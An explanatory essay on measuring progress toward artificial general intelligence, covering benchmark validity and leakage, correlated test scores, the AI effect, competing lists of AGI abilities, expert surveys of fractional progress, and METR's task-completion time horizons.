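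It also matters whether there is an easier way to pass, which may be a special-purpose machine, as with chess, or a shortcut inside a general one. Mitchell's examples of shortcuts come from benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs scored higher on several of these than the people researchers had tested, who were typically paid online workers, and the press declared that computers were better than humans at reading. But programs could often find the right answers from statistical patterns in the questions. Such tests lacked what psychologists call *validity*, because they did not measure what people took them to measure. One simple check is to ask the questions without showing the passage, because if a program still does well, its score has little to do with reading.

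Finally, the answers must not have leaked. Suppose the forecaster learns of a 30% chance that the developers trained the system on the answers to the job trial, in which case it was certain to pass. The chance of a pass becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 if AGI is near, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it is not. The ratio falls from 9 to 2.5, and a pass now raises the estimate to 39% instead of 69%. To prevent such leaks, Epoch AI blocks automated visitors from the pages where it shows models' answers. For its hardest mathematics benchmark, it shows the models' work only on ten questions that were already public.

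### Do scores on different tests rise together?

If one underlying ability contributed to success at many different tasks, success at one would be evidence about the others. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation between scores is about 0.45 to 0.5, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together in a perfectly straight line.

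Researchers summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, a single score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across all the tests. In one common method, if 12 tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the largest component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + 11*r*) / 12

If the tests are unrelated, the share is 8%, equal to one test's share. With *r* = 0.45 it is 50%, the top of the 40 to 50% range that psychologists usually report for people.

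Language models show an even stronger pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took the scores of 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

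Some of the correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks is an effect of time. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Similarly, newer models are better at almost everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. When he subtracted the upward trend on each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%. So models that do well on one benchmark for their release date still tend to do well on others.

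Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that such analyses need a set of tests covering nearly all the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people and does not yet exist for AI. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The second separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

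Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it raises scores everywhere. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and companies pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. Tables of benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But scores on a task that no developer had worked on would rise in the deep world and stay flat in the contingent one. AI's history includes examples of both patterns. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models overtook specialised programs at one language task after another. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.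 In August 2026 it still listed the question as open.

This uncertainty is why a correlation among existing models may not hold for the next one. Companies built the existing models from similar designs and overlapping text, while watching many of the same benchmarks. Krakauer notes that these models are not independent subjects like the people in a psychological study. A model built in a new way may not follow the old pattern, just as Deep Blue did not follow the pattern among human chess champions.

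His data offer slight evidence that this has begun to happen. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among the four models released after September 2024, when companies began selling models that reason at length before they answer, it accounted for only 64%. With only four models, the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and Krakauer accepts that his sample is too small to confirm a change.

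### The AI effect

Critics of the first-step fallacy accuse AI researchers of counting too much as progress, while researchers have long complained that nothing they achieve is allowed to count. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for quipping that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. This happened to chess after 1997, and also to reading printed text aloud and recognising speech.

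Some experimental evidence suggests that news about AI shifts people's standards. In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This supports the suspicion that people defend a special place for themselves. But the researchers asked about being human, not about what a particular test measures, so the finding can't show whether anyone was wrong to stop counting success at chess as evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

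People are sometimes right to decide, after a machine passes a test, that the test was weaker evidence than they had thought. A forecaster in 1990 might have given champion-level chess the same probabilities as the job trial, 0.9 if AGI was near and 0.1 if not. Deep Blue's victory would then have raised the forecaster's estimate that AGI was near from 20% to 69%. Suppose the forecaster later learned how Deep Blue worked, and saw that a fast machine built only for chess could have won even if AGI was not near. Correcting the 0.1 to 0.8 would lower the estimate to 22%. This revision is reasonable because the forecaster has learned what the test required. It would be biased to raise the 0.1 simply because a machine had passed, without finding a limited method that explained the pass.

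One way to tell the two apart is to check whether what the dismissal implies is true. "It only searches chess positions" implied that Deep Blue would be useless at everything else, and it was. Many people took "it only predicts the next word" to mean that a language model could never reason its way to a new proof, which proved wrong. The phrase may fairly describe how developers first train the model, but it does not establish the limits of what the model can do.

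Someone who repeatedly claims that a task requires real intelligence, then withdraws the claim when a machine succeeds at it, is evidently poor at judging what tasks require. They have little reason to trust their next choice of test, or their confidence that machines will fail it.

### The mathematicians' declaration

AI companies have put enormous resources into proving theorems because they regard it as a key to more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this use of their subject. About a week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

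*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration Terence Tao posted on his blog, accepts that language models can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. It calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Famous problems had served as landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies rushing to announce solutions will produce a growing number of true statements that nobody has absorbed.

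A person could hardly solve a famous math problem without understanding something new, so mathematicians could treat a solution as a sign of new understanding. As with chess, this inference relied on how people do the task, but AI can supply a solution before any person has understood it.

More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), which also published two critics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that if machines with enough computing power can solve celebrated problems, we have learned something about the problems. This is the legitimate form of the AI effect, and Nguyen welcomes the machines. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have for decades rewarded mathematicians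 for the number of results they publish. Mathematicians had therefore also been using results as a proxy for understanding.

Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, did not sign either. He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve, as he did when he attempted Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. But he thinks that while some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others, including himself, lean toward wanting to understand so that they can solve problems.

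The declaration is about what mathematics loses when companies use it as a benchmark, and its complaint would hold even if the results were excellent evidence of progress toward AGI. The results are strong evidence in one respect, because nobody can leak the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. A model may still rely on earlier work without crediting it, which also concerns the signatories. The results are weaker evidence of broad ability. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and Epoch AI says it is less clear how far the gains from training extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. Epoch AI has also begun collecting open problems that seem likely to need what people would recognise as a new idea, so that mathematicians can read any AI solution and see whether it contains one.

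## Is there an agreed list of the steps that remain before AGI?

There is no agreed list. Researchers have proposed several since 2012, and these overlap a good deal. But AI has no equivalent of NASA's work breakdown structure, which lists all the work needed to complete a project.

### From preschool to paid work

In October 2009 a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) recall in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that they began without a clear starting point or an agreed target. They chose child development as a guide. One axis of their map follows Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people and culture around them.

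On this map they placed seven scenarios for testing a machine:

- learning to play many different video games, including ones its developers have never seen
- doing what young children do in a preschool, as a robot or a virtual character
- working through the grade-school reading curriculum and passing the children's tests
- understanding a story or scene well enough to retell it in another form, such as a film
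- keeping up with a real high school class as a virtual student
- walking into a stranger's house and making coffee, a test that comes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak
- learning to do most of the jobs people do for pay, a goal that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson set

The tasks drawn from the scenarios are meant to cover 14 areas of competency, such as memory, attention and emotion. In the coffee test, for example, the robot has to follow a gesture toward the kitchen, and it should know that a drip pot works without its lid but a percolator doesn't. Each task needs its own measure of success, numerical where possible.

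The group decided not to put the competencies in order, because some research programmes began with perception and movement and others with language and logic. This was wise, because language models learned to discuss hypothetical events, which Piaget placed in his last stage of development, without learning to grasp or crawl.

Adams and colleagues thought that a system that did well in half of the areas would represent very substantial progress, and that one that did well in 90% would have almost reached AGI. But they called the list intuitive, and said it was probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. One danger was that somebody would write a separate narrow program for each task and add a switch to choose between them. They also repeated an earlier warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements can't necessarily be extended to meet the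 rest.

### How well, and at how many things?

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades systems on *performance*, how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality*, the range of tasks on which it does that well. It does not list the tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares these levels to the car industry's levels of driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds from level 2 upward.

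| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | Matches the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | Matches the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | Matches the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can reach any of these levels narrowly or generally. AlphaGo reached the "virtuoso" level, but only at Go. The chatbots of 2024 were general but only "emerging", and Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that they had not moved up in the paper's 2025 update. Aguilera Briones points out that "Competent AGI" is the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

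This scheme defines the end point but not the steps toward it. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but nobody has settled which tasks count. If level 2 requires competence at most tasks, a system that beats the median skilled adult at 70 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 30 completely has reached it, even if the failures include remembering what somebody told it yesterday. A different choice of 100 tasks might change the result. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also objected that the scheme allows only two values for generality, narrow and general, and proposed five degrees instead.

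### Where GPT-5 lost its points

Hendrycks and colleagues divide AGI into ten abilities. They take these from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability has a set of tasks, and anyone can mark a system's answers by hand. They define AGI as a score of 100%. The table shows the scores they gave, out of ten for each ability.

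| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding patterns, inferring unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Most tasks with sound, pictures or video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mainly making things up |
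| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds, some voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Its scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. Of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks, 22 are for various kinds of memory.

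Some of the zeros may reflect the test as much as the model. One point of the reasoning score is for "adaptation", which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, learns only whether each choice was right, and must notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation. Yet in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it worked out all six rules in an easy version of the card test and all eight in another, and sorted more than 80% of the cards correctly both times. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which may explain part of the difference.

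A list of missing points doesn't show how hard each one will be to gain. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) tried to assess this in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They thought ordinary research and engineering would deal with every weakness except memory storage. Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so although it can hold a great deal of text in working memory, it keeps nothing from one session to the next. Khoja and Hiscott judged that fixing this would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Adam Khoja, who had worked on the Hendrycks paper, put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 at 50%.

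### Evidence from 2026 models

In August 2026, the official page by Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent, but he doubted it would reach 100%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has results on other tests. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, according to 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* But it managed only 59.3% on a set of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. Nobody can convert these figures into points on the Hendrycks scale. They do show the same uneven or "jagged" profile, in which a system is far better than most people at some things and unreliable at others. Astra's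 time horizon is similarly lopsided. It is 12 hours if a 50% success rate will do, but 70 minutes if users want 80%, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026)

Gaps can also close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar environments with no instructions, so it has to work out the goal by experiment, much as in the 2012 video-game scenario. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with an adapter from OpenAI that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

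Keeping earlier reasoning within a task added 37 points on what looks like a test of reasoning. But Astra still seems to forget between tasks. Huxiu notes that Astra invents its own notation to keep track of a new environment, then discards it and cannot build on it in the next one.

### What an average hides

A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and say that such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

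Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness point for point. Fourati uses a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how far this is allowed:

average = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the lowest scores count for more. For example, a system with only two abilities, scored 90 and 10, has an ordinary average of 50. Its result is 30 at *p* = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, and 18 at *p* = −1. As *p* keeps falling, the result approaches 10, the lower of the two scores, which is the one NASA would use to rate a spacecraft.

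Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He started from an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper, which gave GPT-5 58%.) GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's on the ordinary average and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's, so the choice of average changes both the apparent speed of progress and the apparent distance left.

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, however good the rest are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a number a thousand times smaller would have given 8%. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would jump to about 55%. The geometric mean is good for finding a bottleneck, but its sensitivity to a single score makes it a poor gauge of overall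 progress.

The weights are a choice as well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights in order to reward breadth, and accept that others could be reasonable. The effect can be large:

| Weights | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| 10% for each ability | 57% |
| 30% for memory storage, the rest shared equally | 44% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning; the rest shared equally | 79% |

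Someone who thinks general intelligence requires lasting memory could reasonably choose the second row, while an employer who wants reports written might prefer the third. The smaller weights within each ability are also judgements. For example, transcribing speech is worth four points and inferring an unstated rule is worth one.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoids both problems by not adding anything up. It divides cognition into ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

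Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to the system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness. This rule is stricter than the one in *Levels of AGI*, which requires competence at only "most" tasks, although Morris worked on both papers. But the comparison group is easier to beat. A system could write better than most adults and still fall well short of the median professional writer, who is the standard in *Levels of AGI*.

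So far the framework is a plan for measurement. The paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the researchers say that existing tests aren't good enough to profile real ones. When DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026, it offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas with the largest gaps in testing.

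The two lists of ten also differ over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long working memories as "capability contortions", which use one ability to hide the lack of another. DeepMind's researchers would test the whole system with its built-in tools, as long as the people in the comparison have the same ones. They admit that this is awkward, since a person does not become more intelligent by using a calculator. A chatbot that writes notes to itself might therefore pass a memory test under DeepMind's scheme but fail it under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

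### Would a complete list be enough?

DeepMind's researchers only hypothesise that their ten faculties cover what a general system needs. A serious weakness in any of them would show that a system lacks human generality, but the researchers would want to further scrutinise even a system that beat 99% of people on all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the abilities on their list, which makes the list complete by definition. Todd suspects that a system could score 100% on that list and still fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

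A list based on CHC theory may omit abilities that a machine could lack, because psychologists identified the theory's abilities by studying how people's scores differ. If nearly everyone has an ability to the same degree, scores on it hardly vary, so this method would miss it. Recognising a red cup in changing light, one of the skills Brooks worries about, may be such an ability.

A template based on human cognition might also include abilities that an AGI doesn't need. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only example of general intelligence we have. DeepMind's researchers agree more with the critics, and think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. They also note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers. They therefore judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it. People take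 in text through their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly, so the researchers ask only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person reading it.

Another objection is that the abilities may not be separable. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture-puzzle test of reasoning, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when the same puzzles were described in words. Weak vision had probably lowered their scores on a test meant to measure reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that abilities depend on one another; following a film, for example, takes sight, hearing and working memory at once. They separate the abilities to measure them, which is reasonable for diagnosis but makes the list less useful as a list of remaining steps, because one improvement might complete several of them.

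Even the number of items is partly a matter of convenience. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same psychological theory but reduces the ten domains to two, acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, so that its equations can be solved.

Finally, the missing abilities may arrive together. Krakauer notes that arguments about whether language models are generally intelligent divide people much as the general factor divided psychologists. The scores give some support to both sides. Seven of the ten abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but developers had deliberately added sound and pictures, so a single underlying advance can't explain all the gains. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to raise several weak scores at once, including intuitive physics, where the best models of 2025 did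 little better than chance. If they were right, counting the unfinished items overstates the remaining work, though general progress may not supply storage, which stayed at zero in both models.

### What the lists have in common

| Ability | Adams and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Yes | Sight and hearing | Yes |
| Reasoning and planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
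| Memory and learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understanding other people | Yes | Within other abilities | Yes |
| Attention | Yes | Within other abilities | Yes |
| Moving a body | Yes | No | Within generation |
| Speed | No | Yes | Measured separately |
| Motivation | Yes | No | Not one of the ten |

The top half of the table is close to a consensus, but the disagreements in the lower half affect the score. DeepMind's researchers leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks. Seven of the 43 points GPT-5 missed were for speed, so in their view those seven points don't reflect missing cognitive faculties.

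Learning is the only requirement named in *Levels of AGI* and all three lists, and learning that lasts is also the clearest gap in current systems. In August 2025 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all mentioned memory or continual learning as something to work on, according to Khoja and Hiscott. Researchers agree less on what would show that a developer had solved it. Hendrycks and colleagues would ask a system to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, but a chatbot could pass that test by saving notes, without getting better at anything. Adams and colleagues would ask a robot about the occasions when its actions had earned unusually large or small rewards, and expect it to remember those better than ordinary moments.

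## Can the distance to AGI be expressed as a number?

A list of missing abilities doesn't show how long the remaining work will take, and an average of scores depends on how the scores are weighted. Some researchers have therefore looked for a more direct measure of the distance to AGI. One of the simplest attempts put a question to people who had spent decades in the field, instead of using tests.

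### Asking experts how far they have come

The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, asked himself at an AI conference in 2012 how far the field had come in twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human abilities. For the use of probability in AI, the area he knew best, he guessed 5 to 10%. According to Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate*, a few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed and had seen no noticeable acceleration. Over the next five years he put the question to experts in other subfields, about 15 people in all. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because someone defining a field in hindsight could include only what went well.

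If a subfield keeps the same pace, an answer converts directly into a waiting time:

years remaining = 20 / share covered − 20

| Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |

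Answers of 5 to 10% for 20 years of progress imply that the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) calculated a median of 372 years from 2020. A 5% answer given in 2012 produces exactly that figure, since 400 years minus the 20 already covered and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372.

The spread of answers matters as much as the median. Boi Faltings and Henry Kautz both told Hanson that programs for constraint satisfaction, such as finding a timetable that breaks no rules, had reached human level before the twenty years began. The median is the right figure only if AGI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level. AGI would come much later if it had to wait for robotic grasping, and AI Impacts adds that some of the subfields AGI needs may not exist yet.

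In a larger survey in 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers what share of the distance their subfield had covered since they joined it. The 107 usable answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure. Experience explains part of the gap. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while those from the eight researchers with at least twenty years implied 142.

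Veterans and newcomers can disagree in this way even if they remember the same history perfectly. Suppose that between 1996 and 2011 a subfield covers 5% of the distance, then speeds up and covers another 19% by 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen 24% covered in 20 years, which implies 63 more years. Someone who joined in 2011 has seen a fifth of the distance left in 2011 covered in five years, which implies 20 more. The newcomer is right if the faster pace continues, but the veteran's estimate may be better if it was a brief spurt. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought that progress was accelerating, which the simple extrapolation does not account for.

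People also seem not to have thought very hard about their answers. Those who named machine learning as a whole as their subfield gave answers that implied 32 years to human level, while those who named a narrower subfield, such as robotics, gave answers that implied 44. The first figure should be the larger one, because machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

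### A tenth of the way to ten billion dollars

Mark Xu, working from interviews with Carl Shulman, objected that Hanson's method measures progress in the wrong unit. In their example, a dollar that grows by 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, and only 24 more to become ten billion. An investor who measures progress toward ten billion in dollars will think after 217 years that it is a tenth complete, and will expect to wait another 1,957 years. If the investor counts multiplications by ten instead, progress is a tenth complete when the dollar has become ten dollars. That takes 24 years, which gives a roughly correct estimate of 240 years in total.

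AI research resembles the investment because its inputs have grown exponentially. In the two decades before 2012, the computing power available to researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Xu and Shulman asked how much computing another 372 years of "the same rate of progress" would involve:

- The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, that makes it 10⁴⁸ times cheaper.
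- If the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year, developers can also spend about 10⁵ times as much money.
- Together these multiply the computing in the largest training run by 10⁵³. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, so the result is 10⁷⁶.

That is vastly more computation than they estimate the evolution of human intelligence required, and more than ordinary computers could have done with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu and Shulman recognize that the trend would hit physical limits long before then. They conclude that the experts' percentages must rise faster as the inputs grow, with most of the perceived progress coming in the last few times the inputs are multiplied. They point to chimpanzees, whose brains are less than ten times smaller than ours, though few people would call a chimpanzee-level AI 90% of the way to human level.

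One reply is that a lack of ideas, rather than of computing power, may be holding AI back. Perhaps nobody would know how to build AGI even with unlimited computers. An expert who says "5%" would then be describing the supply of ideas, and the figure of 10⁷⁶ operations would be irrelevant. The history of photo recognition supports both sides, since each new field needed its own inventions but backpropagation was of limited use until the hardware improved. Hanson can't easily make this reply, however, because he has suggested that good ideas for algorithms are plentiful and that most of them have to wait for hardware that lets people try them.

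The objection also somewhat weakens the shorter estimates, because the answers from 2016 reflect a period in which the computing used for the largest models grew about tenfold a year, and nobody can pay for that growth for another 30 years. Xu and Shulman show convincingly that a steady 5% every twenty years is a bad model, but they don't show what the right unit is. Nobody can look up a growth rate for "share of the way to human level" as they can for money.

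### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has the great advantage of a unit that everyone understands, hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, first attempt the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which one can write as:

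chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give *b* a value of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

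| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The model's success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute, though METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them properly would require many more very short tasks. The 50% success rate for two-hour tasks is an average, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

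The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. METR timed contractors who had never seen the code before, so an employee who has worked on it for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

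METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizons of the best models had grown nearly exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. These doublings may not provide the unit that Hanson's survey lacked, because they may not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between two and 30 minutes long. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

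### The November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even its newly enlarged task set nearly saturated, and the organisation's website warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November METR published an update based on new tasks, some of which would take people far longer than anything in the old set. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

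On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

The update also includes tasks that require judgement, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR placed models "clearly below the bar" on the design task a year ago, and now places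 newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. This works well when a program can check a proof or run some code, but badly when the result is a research direction whose value will only become clear in two years. That would explain why judgement lags. It also means that the 3.6-month doubling time can't be assumed to apply to judgement tasks. METR has only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

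Critics had found a similar gap in the original results. METR had rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning the features that make real work harder than a tidy exercise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

### How much to trust the longest horizons

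A curve is only as reliable as the data near the point where it crosses 50%. For the best models, that point lies among the longest tasks, which are few. Of the 31 long tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five had lengths measured by timing people. The other lengths were estimated, as are most of the human times in the November update.

In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally and preferred to look at the tasks themselves. The set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

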